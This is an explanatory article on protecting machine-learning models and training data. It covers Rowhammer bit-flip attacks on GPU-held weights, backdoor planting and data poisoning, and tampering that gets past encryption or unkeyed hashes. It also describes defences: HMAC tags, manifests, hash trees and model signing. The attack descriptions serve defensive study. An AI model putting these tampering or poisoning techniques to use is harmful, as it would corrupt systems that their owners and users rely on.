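The last flip multiplies the weight by 65,536. The first exponent bit is 0 in every weight with an absolute value below 2, which includes nearly all weights in most networks. A network multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the products, so a single weight of 2,048 can outweigh thousands of normal ones.

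Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to cause such flips in the memory of a separate graphics card, Nvidia's A6000. They found eight bits they could flip and tried four on five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. Two of the four landed on the first exponent bit, and each cut accuracy from an average of 71% to about 0.1%, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two landed on fraction bits and changed average accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but with one of the exponent flips, eight attempts were enough to destroy over 99% of the models' accuracy on average. The attacker had to share the GPU with the victim, and the GPU's error correction was off. Two other GPUs, an RTX 3080 and an A100, showed no flips.

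Many models store weights as 8-bit integers with a common scale, so they have no exponent to flip. A flip can change the integer by at most 128, for instance from 3 to −125, which makes the weight about as large in magnitude as the largest weights with the same scale. Random flips therefore do little damage. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which 100 random flips reduced accuracy by less than 1%. But in its own experiments, ten carefully chosen flips cut an image model's accuracy from about 70% to 0.18%.

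*SBFA* (2025) tested several language models and number formats and reported that one well-chosen bit flip could bring accuracy close to zero. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, found that the effect of a single flip varies a great deal. They simulated flips in three language models, using five published methods to choose 64 bits each per model and flipping one bit at a time. With one of these methods, AttentionBreaker, 62 of the 64 flips cut Mistral-7B's accuracy on a multiple-choice exam by at least half, while none cut Gemma-2-2B's by even a tenth.

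In Llama-2-7B, 63 of that method's 64 flips reduced the model's accuracy by 10% to 50% of its original value. A model reduced to random guessing would fall within this range, because the unaltered model answered 47.1% of the four-option questions correctly and guessing gives 25%, a relative loss of 47%. Perplexity rose from about 8 to more than 1,000 in 61 of the 64 cases. At least 14 of the flips chosen by a second method reduced accuracy by less than 10%, although the model then gave the same answer to more than half the questions.

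An attacker may not need a copy of the target to find damaging bits. After choosing which bits to flip in Llama-2-7B, Wang and colleagues also flipped the bits at the same positions in three models that other teams had built from it to handle images. All 64 of the AttentionBreaker flips cut accuracy by at least half. A company's secret model may therefore share many weak points with the public model it was fine-tuned from.

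Planting a backdoor through memory faults is harder than wrecking a model, because the attacker needs particular bits to flip and others to stay as they are. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), earlier attack designs did not account for all the flips that Rowhammer causes on a particular chip. Unintended flips can ruin the model or mask the backdoor's effect, so success on one device does not carry over to another.

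### Checking the parameters again

If a program checks a file and then reads it again to load the model, someone can replace the file between the two reads. The program can prevent this by reading the file once and loading the same bytes it checked. If the main processor checks the parameters and then copies them to the GPU, someone could also change them after the check. Spoczynski and Melara propose computing the hashes on the GPU instead, partly to save time, since hashing a 100 GB model on the main processor can take several minutes. They say the GPU takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which looks optimistic because just reading a gigabyte takes a millisecond at 1 TB per second, the GPU memory speed they quote. Hardware proof that nobody has tampered with the check itself has to wait for later Intel technology.

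An owner can repeat the check while the model runs. But if the check runs every hour and a bit flips one minute after a check, the model can give wrong answers for the next 59 minutes. The attacker may also be able to time the attack to avoid the checks. Several research groups have therefore built checks into the model's normal operation that verify the weights each time the processor reads them.

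Li and colleagues divide the weights into groups and keep two check bits for each group in memory on the processor chip, which they assume the attacker cannot alter. A secret key determines which weights to add and which to subtract, and the check bits are computed from the total. In an image model, the method detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 bit flips chosen by the attacker and added less than 1% to the running time. When a group fails the check, the program sets all its weights to zero, which raised accuracy from 0.18% to between 61% and 66%, depending on group size.

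*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) computes an 8-bit hash for each of the layers where bit flips do the most damage, reading the weights in a secret order. It caught every attack in the paper's tests, also for less than 1% extra time. Changing one weight in a protected layer always changes the hash, but changing several has a 1 in 256 chance of leaving it the same. The method does not detect flips in the other layers. These checks are fast because they are much weaker than a full authentication tag, for which the chance that altered weights still match is negligible.

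Newer designs build stronger checks into the chip. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) hides keyed check values in the lowest bits of the weights. The chip can start calculating after a quick check but holds back its results until a 128-bit tag over a longer stretch of weights also matches. For a small language model, this added 0.41% to the time needed to read the weights, compared with 1.95% for a conventional design with separate tags, though the checking circuit was 28% larger. Hiding the values raised perplexity by less than 0.4% on average. *SANAI* (2026) also stores check bits inside the weights and detects any single bit flip. It adds 0.41% to the chip's area and no delay, but it was tested only on a small image model. Both designs need new hardware, so an owner cannot add them to an existing GPU.

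All these methods compare the running model with an approved version. Qi and colleagues explicitly exclude malicious models that the owner has authorised, and a backdoor inserted before the model was tagged would pass their checks on every read.

### Error-correcting memory

Many GPUs can already repair some flipped bits. With error correction switched on, the workstation GPUs in these studies appear to store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. The hardware uses no secret key and computes a matching check byte whenever a program writes a new value in the normal way, so error correction does not detect an intruder who has permission to write to the model's memory.

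Error correction would have fixed all eight bit flips in the GPUHammer experiments. Lin and colleagues found that it slowed machine-learning tasks on the A6000 by 3% to 10%, and its check bytes take up about 6% of the memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) found two cloud companies that rented out such GPUs with error correction off by default.

In *GPUThor* (2026), Lin, Qu and colleagues showed that error correction is not enough against a stronger Rowhammer attack. In four memory banks of an A6000 with error correction on, they caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, about one an hour. Each shut down the GPU until someone reset it. In another case, three bits flipped together, and the hardware treated this as a single-bit error and flipped a fourth bit instead of reporting a fault. If the data had been model weights, the model would have kept running with wrong parameters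 and no warning. The attack did not work on the newer GPUs they tested or on those with other types of memory.

They used the errors to take control of the host computer, not to alter a model. This may be worse for a model's owner than a changed weight, because someone who fully controls the computer can replace the model, switch off the checks and possibly read the secret key.

OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing for research, passed on Nvidia's advice to switch on error correction but not rely on it alone. Nvidia also recommends restricting the GPU's access to the host computer's memory, reviewing who shares each GPU, and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. A rise in corrected errors can be an early sign of an attack, but Lin and colleagues found in the GPUThor tests that the counter largely stops rising after a few thousand errors. An administrator who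 only checks whether the count is rising could therefore miss an ongoing attack.

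## Computing and checking an authentication tag with a shared key

A check that runs every time a chip reads a weight has to be short to be fast enough. A training set or model file on disk needs a check only when a program is about to use it, so there is time to compute a full authentication tag. Computing the tag takes a few lines of code with a standard library. It takes more care to decide which bytes the tag covers and what the program does when a tag doesn't match.

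### The procedure

Take record 4,017 of the spam filter's training set again. It consists of a record number, a label and the text of an email. Protecting it takes seven steps:

1. Generate a secret key K with a cryptographic random number generator, and store it where people who can edit the data cannot read it.
2. Encode the record number, label and text as one string of bytes, M, so that two different records can never produce the same string.
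3. Compute the tag T = MAC(K, M).
4. Store T next to the record or in a separate file. T does not have to be secret.
5. Just before training, read the record again, encode it in the same way as M′, and compute T′ = MAC(K, M′).
6. Compare T′ with T.
7. If they differ, or if T is missing, refuse to train.

The draft NIST standard *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (Sönmez Turan and Brandão, 2024) requires the key to have at least 128 bits, come from an approved generator, and be used for nothing else. A password is unsuitable because anyone who has one record and its tag can try candidate keys on their own computer until one reproduces the tag. At a billion guesses a second, trying every password of eight lowercase letters takes about three and a half minutes, while trying every 128-bit key would take about 10²² years.

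The comparison in step 6 can reveal the correct tag through its timing. Ordinary comparison functions stop at the first byte that differs, so they take slightly longer when more of the leading bytes are right. An attacker who can submit guesses to a checking service and time the answers precisely could find a 32-byte tag one byte at a time, in at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses. Most cryptographic libraries have a comparison function that always takes the same time. The attack is unlikely against a training job that runs once a night, but using the safe function takes no extra effort.

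### How HMAC computes the tag

HMAC is the usual choice for the MAC in steps 3 and 5. Its formula is

HMAC(K, M) = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which reads its input in 64-byte blocks and returns 32 bytes. K₀ is the key with zeros added at the end to fill one block. The sign ‖ joins two strings, and ⊕ gives 1 where the bits of two strings differ and 0 where they agree. The constants ipad and opad (for "inner pad" and "outer pad") are the bytes 00110110 and 01011100, each repeated 64 times. Combining each with K₀ using ⊕ gives two different blocks. The inner hash covers the first block and the record. The outer hash covers the second block and the result of the inner hash, and its 32-byte output is the tag.

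A simpler tag, the single hash H(K ‖ M) of the key and the record, allows easy forgeries, as Blanton (2025) warns in *Protecting Data at Rest III*. SHA-256 computes hᵢ = f(mᵢ, hᵢ₋₁) from each input block mᵢ and the previous result hᵢ₋₁, and the last result is the hash. Anyone who sees the tag H(K ‖ M) can therefore continue the computation with extra blocks and get the correct tag for a longer record without knowing K. If the training program uses the last label it finds in a record, the attacker can append "label: legitimate" to a phishing email. HMAC prevents this because its outer hash hides the inner result, which the attacker would need to continue the computation.

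Sönmez Turan and Brandão cite proofs that telling HMAC with SHA-256 apart from a random function takes at least about 2¹²⁸ computations. The proofs assume that f behaves like a random function, which nobody has proved.

In April 2026 the formal standard was still NIST's *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2008). NIST had proposed in June 2025 to withdraw it, partly because it lacks the block sizes for the newer SHA-3 hash functions, and to move its content to Sönmez Turan and Brandão's document, which was still a draft. The formula is the same in both. The draft no longer approves the old hash function SHA-1 for authentication tags, so a new system should use SHA-256 or another function on its list.

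### What an attacker without the key cannot do

Cryptographers define the security of a MAC with a game. The attacker does not know K but may choose messages M₁, …, M_q, one after another, and receives the correct tag MAC(K, Mᵢ) for each. The attacker then has to produce a message M\* and a tag T\*, and wins if

M\* is not among M₁, …, M_q, and T\* = MAC(K, M\*).

The MAC is unforgeable if every attacker with a feasible amount of computing power has only a negligible chance of winning. M\* does not have to be meaningful, so a valid tag on a new string of random bytes counts as a break.

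The definition lets the attacker choose which messages get tagged, as many training pipelines do. Anyone can email the spam filter's users, and if the company tags every email it collects, the sender obtains a tag on a message of their choice. The definition requires that even thousands of such tags do not help the sender tag a record that the company never tagged.

An attacker can always try to guess a tag. A random guess at a 128-bit tag is right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and N different guesses raise this to N/2¹²⁸. An attacker who submitted a billion guesses a second for a century would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of success.

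The definition does not cover freshness, completeness or truth, though a data owner might expect all three. Blanton notes that a replayed message passes the check, so if the company corrects a label on Thursday, an intruder can put back Wednesday's record and its tag. Deleting a record along with its tag leaves every other tag valid. A label that was already wrong when it was tagged also passes.

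### Why a hash stored beside the data fails

An intruder who can rewrite both a dataset and the hash stored beside it can make the two match again, because computing a hash requires no secret. If the stored value is an HMAC tag, the intruder can still overwrite it, but cannot compute a valid tag for the altered dataset without the shared key.

A hash without a key is enough if the intruder cannot access the reference value. *Trainwreck* (Zahálka, 2023) describes an attacker who breaks into a company's systems and replaces its training images with altered copies. The number of images and all the labels stay the same, and no colour value changes by more than 8 steps out of 255. When every image was altered, one network's accuracy on a standard ten-class dataset fell from 88% to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A model that had already been trained on other images, and was retraining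 only its last layer, lost about two percentage points.

Zahálka's defence is to keep clean copies of the data in several places with separate access, and to compare the SHA-256 or SHA-512 hashes of the training images with those of the clean copies. This would detect every altered image. However, the company has to update the protected hashes after each legitimate edit, and everyone who makes such edits needs a way to update them. With HMAC, the company only has to keep the key from the intruder, and the key can stay the same when the data changes.

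Zahálka also warns against the older hash function MD5, because an attacker might add bytes to a poisoned file until its hash matches the original's. In the practical attacks on MD5, however, the attacker has to create the clean and poisoned files together. This is still a danger for a dataset that accepts contributions, because someone could submit a harmless image, wait until a reviewer has approved it and recorded its hash, and later replace it with a poisoned image that has the same hash.

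### Why encryption alone fails

Encryption keeps an intruder from reading the data, but in counter mode, a common way of using a cipher such as AES, the intruder can still change a record usefully without being able to read it. The cipher turns the key and a running counter into a stream of random-looking bits S. The program encrypts the data P as C = P ⊕ S and decrypts it as P = C ⊕ S. Flipping one bit of C therefore flips the same bit of P.

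Suppose each record stores its label as the character 0 for legitimate or 1 for spam. In the usual encoding, the bytes for these two characters differ only in the last bit.

| | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| Label "0" | 00110000 |
| Key stream | 10110110 |
| Stored ciphertext | 10000110 |
| Ciphertext after the intruder flips the last bit | 10000111 |
| Decrypted label, now "1" | 00110001 |

The intruder needs to know the label's position in the file, which the file format usually reveals, but doesn't need to know the key or the current label. Flipping the label bit in every record reverses all the labels. Decryption produces no error, because every ciphertext decrypts to some plaintext.

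In CBC mode, according to slides from FrisiaCrypt (2022), a flipped bit scrambles one 16-byte block and flips one bit in another, so an attacker who accepts some scrambled email text can still change a label. In XTS, the usual mode for disk encryption, a flipped bit scrambles its whole block, and the attacker can't choose the new content. A scrambled label would probably make the training program stop, but a few scrambled pixels in an uncompressed image probably would not. NIST's *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (2026) announces a draft that approves the mode for confidentiality.

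NSA and its partners advise encrypting training data with AES-256. That name specifies a cipher and a key length but not a mode, and the mode determines whether the encryption also detects changes to the data.

### Alternatives to HMAC, with and without encryption

A team that wants both secrecy and protection against changes can combine encryption with HMAC. Blanton recommends encrypting first and then computing the tag over the ciphertext, with a different key for each step. A tag over the unencrypted record can leak information. For example, two identical records have the same HMAC tag, so someone who sees only the tags can tell that the records are equal.

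AES-GCM encrypts and authenticates data in one operation with one key. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007) specified it for NIST. It encrypts in counter mode and computes a tag of up to 128 bits over the ciphertext. The tag can also cover data that stays readable, such as the record number, so that nobody can attach one record's ciphertext to another record's number without being detected. If the tag doesn't match, decryption returns an error instead of the data. Each encryption needs a nonce, a value that must never be used twice with the same key. One operation can handle at most about 69 GB, so a 100 GB model file has to be split. GMAC is the same method without the encryption.

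CMAC, which Dworkin specified in an earlier part of the same series, also uses a block cipher, usually AES, but leaves the data itself unencrypted. It cuts the record into 16-byte blocks, combines each block with the previous result and encrypts the combination. It also combines the last block with a value derived from the key, which prevents forgeries that exploit records of different lengths. The final result is the tag.

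| Method | Built from | Hides the data | Needs a nonce | Where it fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HMAC | Hash function | No | No | Files and records on ordinary computers |
| CMAC | Block cipher | No | No | Cameras, sensors and other small devices that have an AES circuit |
| GMAC | Block cipher | No | Yes | Systems that already use AES-GCM and manage nonces well |
| AES-GCM | Block cipher | Yes | Yes | Confidential records, such as medical data |

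For a training set that isn't secret, HMAC is the safest default because it has no nonce to get wrong. If outsiders need to check the data, the owner needs a digital signature instead of any of these methods.

NIST is revising its GCM and CMAC standards. It decided to drop GCM tags shorter than 96 bits (NIST, 2024), but in June 2026 it was still collecting comments and had not published a draft (NIST, *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments*, 2026). For CMAC, it proposed requiring tags of at least 32 bits and generally recommending at least 64 (NIST, 2025), and in April 2025 it decided to go ahead. Full 128-bit AES tags already meet all these limits.

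### A million emails

Suppose the spam filter's training set has a million emails with an average length of 10,000 bytes, or 10 GB. The company computes one HMAC-SHA-256 tag for each record, over the record number, label and text together. At 32 bytes each, the tags take up 32 MB, about 0.3% as much as the data. Storing them as readable text, with two characters per byte, doubles that.

Computing the tags for 10 GB of emails takes less than a minute or so. Spoczynski and Melara put the time for hashing a 100 GB model on a main processor at several minutes. If "several" means three to eight, hashing 10 GB would take roughly 20 to 50 seconds. The encyclopedia article *Galois/Counter Mode* cites a measurement of 3.5 processor cycles per byte for AES-GCM on Intel chips with special instructions for it, or about 12 seconds for 10 GB on one 3 GHz core. Reading the emails from a slow disk may take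 longer than either calculation.

HMAC hashes the record only once, and the second hash covers just two blocks. For a 10,000-byte email, HMAC adds three blocks to the about 157 that a plain hash processes, or 2%. The share is larger for short records. A 50-byte record takes four blocks instead of one. Two of those four depend only on the key, so a program can process them once and reuse the results for all records, as Sönmez Turan and Brandão describe. That halves the work for the 50-byte record, but the program has to keep the stored results as secret as the key.

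Now an intruder changes the label of record 4,017 from "spam" to "legitimate". Before the next training run, the program encodes the record again and gets a different string, because the label is part of it. The tag computed from that string looks unrelated to the stored one, differing on average in half of its 256 bits. The other 999,999 tags match, so the company knows which record to restore from a backup and can look at who had access to it.

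A single tag over the whole 10 GB file would need only 32 bytes and take about as long to compute as separate tags for each record. It would also reveal missing or reordered records, which separate tags don't do on their own. But it could not show which record had changed, and the company would have to hash all 10 GB again after every legitimate edit.

### Mistakes in practice, and how to find them

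With image datasets, it is easy to tag the data and mistakenly leave out the labels. Many datasets store the pictures as files and the labels in a separate table, or use the folder name as the label. A script that tags only the picture files then covers none of the labels. Moving a picture from the folder "truck" to the folder "car" relabels it without changing a byte of the file. Dahme's attack on the vehicle sounds changed 48 labels and no recordings, so tags over the recordings alone would all have matched. The mistake causes no errors in normal operation, but the team can test for it by changing one label in a test copy and running the check, which should fail if the tags cover the labels.

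The same test can miss a faulty encoding. Suppose a program joins the label and the text without a separator, and the labels are class numbers. A record with label 1 and the text "0 items left" and a record with label 10 and the text " items left" both become "10 items left". An intruder can therefore move the zero from the text to the label, which changes the record from class 1 to class 10 while the tag stays valid. HMAC is working correctly, since its input is the same both times. Writing the length before each field prevents this. The first record becomes "1:1,12:0 items left" and the second "2:10,11: items left". A separator such as a comma is safe only if it can never occur inside a field. NIST also has a hash function for lists of strings, TupleHash, and NIST's *SHA-3 Derived Functions* (2026) announces a draft revision of the document that defines it. Sönmez Turan and Brandão asked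 for comments on whether to approve TupleHash for use in HMAC, so it is not yet on their list.

An encoding can also have the opposite error and give different bytes for the same record. A new version of a library might write the fields in a different order or print 0.5 as 0.50. This shows up as many mismatches right after a software update, although nobody has edited the data. It is less dangerous than the first error, but people may learn to ignore mismatches because of it. The usual remedy is to tag the stored bytes, or to specify every detail of the encoding and give it a version number that the tag also covers.

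In AES-GCM, the worst mistake is using a nonce twice. The tag is

T = GHASH(H, A, C) ⊕ E(K, N)

where A is the readable data, C the ciphertext and N the nonce. E(K, N) is a value that the cipher computes from the key and the nonce. GHASH is a polynomial in a secret value H, and H depends only on the key. If two records have the same nonce, combining their tags with ⊕ cancels E(K, N). What remains is an equation in which H is the only unknown, and the attacker can solve it for a small number of candidates. With H, as Packt's *GCM security* explains, the attacker can fabricate tags for other ciphertexts. The repeated key stream also leaks information about the two records' contents.

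Packt quotes NIST's requirement that the probability of repeating a nonce under one key must not exceed 2⁻³², or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. With properly random 96-bit nonces, the probability for a million records is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. Repetitions are more likely to come from programming errors, such as a counter that restarts from zero or two servers that both count from zero with the same key. The nonces are stored with the records, so a team can find repetitions by searching for duplicates. If it finds any, it should stop using the key and stop trusting tags that someone could have forged with it.

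Some programs shorten tags to save space. Sönmez Turan and Brandão allow HMAC tags as short as 32 bits, but call for a careful risk analysis below 64. They also require a limit on failed checks for each key. With 64-bit tags and an acceptable forgery risk of 2⁻⁴⁰, that limit is 2²⁴, or about 17 million. With 32-bit tags, an intruder who alters all million emails and guesses a tag for each has about a 1 in 4,300 chance that at least one passes. The attempt would also cause nearly a million failed checks, so anyone counting them would notice. Shortening the tags from 32 bytes to 4 would save only 28 MB on a 10 GB dataset.

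GCM leaves less margin for error than HMAC in this respect. Ericsson (2025) pointed out in comments to NIST that the chance of forging a GCM tag depends on the length of the data and on earlier forgery attempts, whereas with an ideal tag it would depend only on the tag's length.

A program can also do all of this correctly and then ignore the result. Typically, it logs the mismatch in a file that nobody reads and goes on training. Another error is to accept records that have no tag, which lets an intruder avoid the check by deleting the tag. Logs of past runs can reveal the first error if they contain mismatches for runs that still produced a model. A more reliable method is to test a copy of the pipeline, altering one record and removing the tag from another in separate runs. Each change should stop the run.

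Dropping the records that fail verification and training on the rest lets an intruder choose which data to exclude from training. In Dahme's dataset, damaging one byte in each of the roughly 182 truck recordings used for training would remove the whole class. A program that drops records should at least stop when more than a handful fail, or when the failures are concentrated in one class, and let a person decide whether to continue.

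## Covering the whole training pipeline and choosing who holds the keys

A tag stops matching as soon as anyone changes the data, and a training pipeline changes its data at every stage. People label the collected emails, one program strips out formatting, another splits the records into a training set and a test set, and training produces a model, which is a file with entirely different bytes. One tag can't cover all these stages, so each stage has to check what it receives and tag what it passes on, because an intruder can use any gap between two stages.

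### What to authenticate at each hand-over

For the spam filter, the hand-overs could look like this:

| Hand-over | What to authenticate | What an intruder could do without the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection to labelling | The raw emails, with their source and date of arrival | Replace or delete emails |
| Labelling to preprocessing | Each label together with its email, and who assigned it | Flip labels |
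| Preprocessing to storage | The processed records, the program that made them and the input it used | Add a trigger |
| Storage to training | The complete training and test sets, and which record belongs to which | Undo corrections or move records between the sets |
| Set-up of the training run | Training code, settings, random seeds and any pretrained model | Swap the pretrained model or alter the code |
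| Training to release | Every file of the finished model | Edit or replace the parameters |

Dahme rated the stages of the vehicle-sound pipeline in a similar way. Dahme rated the label files and the files that split the data as most exposed to label flipping, and the raw recordings and the program that processes them as most exposed to backdoors. These ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement. Dahme also mistakenly lists hashes of the processed sound files as a defence against label flipping, though the label-flipping attack in the same paper leaves those files unchanged.

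The test set needs the same protection as the training set. Per-class accuracy would have exposed Dahme's attack on trucks, but if an intruder also relabels the trucks in the test set as cars, the model's wrong answers count as correct.

Preprocessing is the hardest stage to check because its output is supposed to differ from its input. If the program is deterministic, a second machine under someone else's control can repeat the work and compare hashes. Repeating only a sample takes less computation but can easily miss a small attack. If an intruder alters 250 records in a million, a random sample of 1,000 will include at least one of them only about 22% of the time.

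### Deletion, reordering and old versions

Besides deleting records or putting back old versions, an intruder without the key can copy one record a thousand times so that it counts for more in training. All the tags still match, because each covers only its own record. The intruder can also reorder records undetected unless the tags cover the record numbers and the program checks their sequence. Reordering hardly matters if training shuffles the records, but it can give records the wrong labels if the labels are in a separate file and the program matches the two files line by line.

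The company can prevent all this by protecting the set as a whole with a manifest, such as

name ‖ version ‖ N ‖ h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ h_N

where N is the number of records and hᵢ the hash of record i. It computes one tag over the manifest. The record hashes need no key, because nobody can change one without invalidating that tag. Before training, the program checks the tag, hashes every record and compares the results with the list. A missing, extra or moved record changes the list. The name stops an intruder from substituting a different dataset that the company has tagged with the same key.

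The version number alone does not stop someone from restoring an old version. Suppose version 7 has the wrong label on a phishing email and version 8 corrects it. If an intruder restores all of version 7, including its manifest and tag, the data, manifest and tag all match. The program can reject version 7 only if it has a reliable record that the current version is 8. The company can store that number where people who edit the data cannot change it. It can also enter the hash of each new manifest in an append-only log, in which nobody can alter or remove earlier entries. The NSA and its partners recommend a signed, append-only ledger of data changes.

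A flat list is inconvenient for checking a single record, because the tag covers all million hashes and the person checking needs the whole 32 MB. A hash tree solves this by combining the hashes in pairs. With four records,

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

and the manifest contains the root instead of the list. To check record 3, an auditor needs the authenticated root, h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor hashes the record to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with that and compares the result with the root. Each further level doubles the number of records and adds one hash to the check. Twenty levels are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records, so checking one email in a million takes 20 hashes from the tree, or 640 bytes. After a legitimate edit, the company recomputes only the record's own hash and the 20 above it.

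Dahme proposes such a tree for the sound recordings, with each lowest-level hash covering a recording's identifier, label and files. The published formula joins the identifier and label without a separator, so anyone who implements it should add the length of each field.

The 20 hashes show that a record belongs to the set, but not that the set is complete. A program that loads records one at a time must also confirm that it received every position from 1 to N exactly once.

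Shuffling makes it awkward to rebuild a list or tree of record hashes in its original order, especially when the data comes from several sources. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) adds the hashes together instead. Order does not affect a sum, so the program can keep a running total for each source while it loads shuffled batches onto the GPU, then compare each total with the one the source signed. Removing a record from the dataset takes one subtraction.

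The method's totals are complete only after the model has trained on all the data, so if they don't match, the team has to discard the model. An attacker can also search for false records whose hashes add up to the right total, so the sums must be much longer than ordinary hashes. Gan and Ghodsi use 64 bytes, while common versions of the method use 2,048. In their description, the hash of an image covers its pixels but not its label, so the check would miss flipped labels.

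### A chain of manifests from data to model

Manifests are more useful when they identify the inputs each object was made from. VAMP, the design by Stokes and colleagues at Microsoft, adapts an earlier system for authenticating news photos and videos. Every dataset, program and model gets a signed manifest containing an identifier, SHA-2 hashes and links to the manifests of the objects it came from. A fine-tuned model's manifest, for example, links to the pretrained model's manifest and can also link to the manifest of the new training data. If a batch of data later turns out to be poisoned, the owner can follow the links forwards to find every model that used it.

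For large datasets, VAMP can hash minibatches, the small groups of records that training processes together, so the program can check each group during training, before using it. But the dataset's creator has to compute a separate set of hashes for every group size the training team might choose, and the groups must contain the same records on every pass. Hashing each record separately avoids both restrictions.

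VAMP can also enter manifests in a shared ledger, which records the order in which they appeared. A signature alone does not establish that order, because the signer's clock may be wrong or set by an attacker.

Stokes and colleagues built VAMP as a web service, but they report no experiment in which anyone attacked a pipeline it protected. They also assume that all the computers and software are secure, so their analysis excludes tampering on the preprocessing machine before it computes the manifest. In a real company, that machine may be one of the easier places to attack.

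### Shared-key tags or signatures

Most published designs for machine learning combine hashes with digital signatures. VAMP, Sentry, Dahme's pipeline and the main standard for signing models all do. A company can replace the signature on a manifest with an HMAC tag without changing the rest of the design, but only if the party that creates the tag and the party that checks it trust each other.

Within one such group, tags are fast and simple, and nobody needs certificates. However, the same key makes and checks a tag, so anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance. An intern who checks tags with the shared key could alter a file and give it a valid new tag, and no outsider could trace that tag to the intern. NIST's draft guidance on key management (Barker and Barker, 2025) lists non-repudiation (evidence that keeps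 a signer from later denying a signature) as a service of signature keys, but not of symmetric keys.

Signatures therefore suit publishers with many users, external labelling firms and anyone who may have to answer to a regulator. Many companies will need both signatures and tags. A labelling firm can sign its manifest, and the company can verify the signature when the data arrives and use tags between its own pipeline stages.

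Speed is seldom a reason to choose HMAC tags over signatures for a whole dataset, because a manifest needs only one signature. Size can matter when each record is signed separately. ML-DSA-65, the signature method Dahme recommends, produces 3,309-byte signatures, so signing a million emails one by one would add 3.3 GB to a 10 GB dataset, compared with 32 MB for HMAC tags.

Dahme chose ML-DSA-65 because it should resist quantum computers. NIST's draft warns that future quantum computers are likely to break the older methods RSA and ECDSA. Dahme worries that someone could archive signed manifests now and use them to forge a dataset's history later. The forger would need only the public key and people who still accept it, not the archived manifests. Entries made in an append-only log before such forgery became possible would show which manifests are genuine. HMAC with SHA-256 is not vulnerable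 to this kind of forgery.

The joint guidance that NSA and its partners issued in May 2025 also relies on hashes and signatures, and its list of best practices does not include keyed tags. It recommends AES-256 encryption, a quantum-resistant signature on the original data, and a signature on each revision by whoever made it. Signing a million automatically cropped images by hand is impractical, so in practice the program that crops them would sign one manifest with its own key.

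The guidance also says to store each permanent change as a new entry with a description, instead of overwriting the old entry. Before a training run, the team should verify the database's certificate. If verification fails, they should abort the run and audit the whole database. A valid certificate only identifies the database or its owner, so the team still has to compare the records with a signed manifest.

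### Separating, replacing and losing keys

If one key protects the whole pipeline, the labelling team can forge the release team's tags. Giving each hand-over its own key limits a thief or a dishonest employee to that hand-over. The company does not have to store all these keys. NIST's draft describes key-derivation keys, from which a program computes the others. In simplified form,

K_labels = HMAC(K_master, "labels 2026")

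gives the key for the labels. Someone who steals K_labels cannot feasibly work out K_master or the other keys. K_master needs the strongest protection, and the company should use it for nothing except deriving keys.

Regularly replacing keys limits how much a thief can forge with any one of them. Each tag needs a key identifier beside it so that the program can select the right key. The company can keep an old key for checking only, or check each old tag and then replace it with one computed with the new key. If the company uses manifests, it has to replace only one tag per dataset version instead of a million.

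A hardware security module is a device that stores keys and computes tags internally, so intruders cannot copy the keys. The US standard FIPS 140-3 sets requirements for cryptographic devices, and NSA and its partners recommend storing data on devices that comply with it. An intruder who takes over a computer that is allowed to use the module can still request valid tags for poisoned data.

A module or key service can reduce the main drawback of shared keys if it separates permission to make tags from permission to check them. The labelling team can request tags, while the training team can only submit a manifest with its tag and learn whether they match. The training team never holds the key, so it cannot forge tags, but the people who administer the service still could.

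If someone steals a key, the company can no longer rely on any tag made with it, even one from years before the theft, because the thief can make new tags that look just as old. The company has to stop accepting the key and find data that the thief could not have changed, such as an offline backup or a version whose manifest hash was in an append-only log before the theft. It can then tag that data with a new key. It also has to examine or retrain every model it trained after the earliest possible date of the theft.

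A stolen signing key is worse in one respect, because the thief can deceive everyone who trusts the matching public key. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes short-lived certificates as an emerging standard. With Sigstore, a widely used system of this kind, signers log in with an existing account, receive a certificate that soon expires, and leave a record in a public log, so there is no long-term key to steal. Someone who takes over the account can still sign, but the owner can find the signature in the log.

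In the SolarWinds attack, the intruders inserted their code while the company was building its software, and the company then signed the result as usual. Better protection of the key would not have helped, although CoSAI cites the incident as an example of a leaked key.

### Signing released models

Model signing became a practical option in 2025. In April, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a library that signs and verifies models of any size and format (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, has also integrated the OpenSSF specification, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025).

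A model consists of several files, including parameters, settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If each file had its own signature, an attacker could combine genuine files from different versions. The specification therefore puts the hashes of all the files into one manifest and requires a single signature over it, stored separately from the model. To verify a model, a user checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. The publisher can sign through Sigstore, with traditional certificates or with a plain key pair.

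CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with it in between. Users should verify the signature after downloading the model and ideally again just before loading it. CoSAI describes three levels of adoption: organisations start by signing files, then link each model's signature to those of its sources, and finally sign detailed claims about training data, methods and test results that software can check against company rules. A signature on such a claim shows who made it, but not that it is true.

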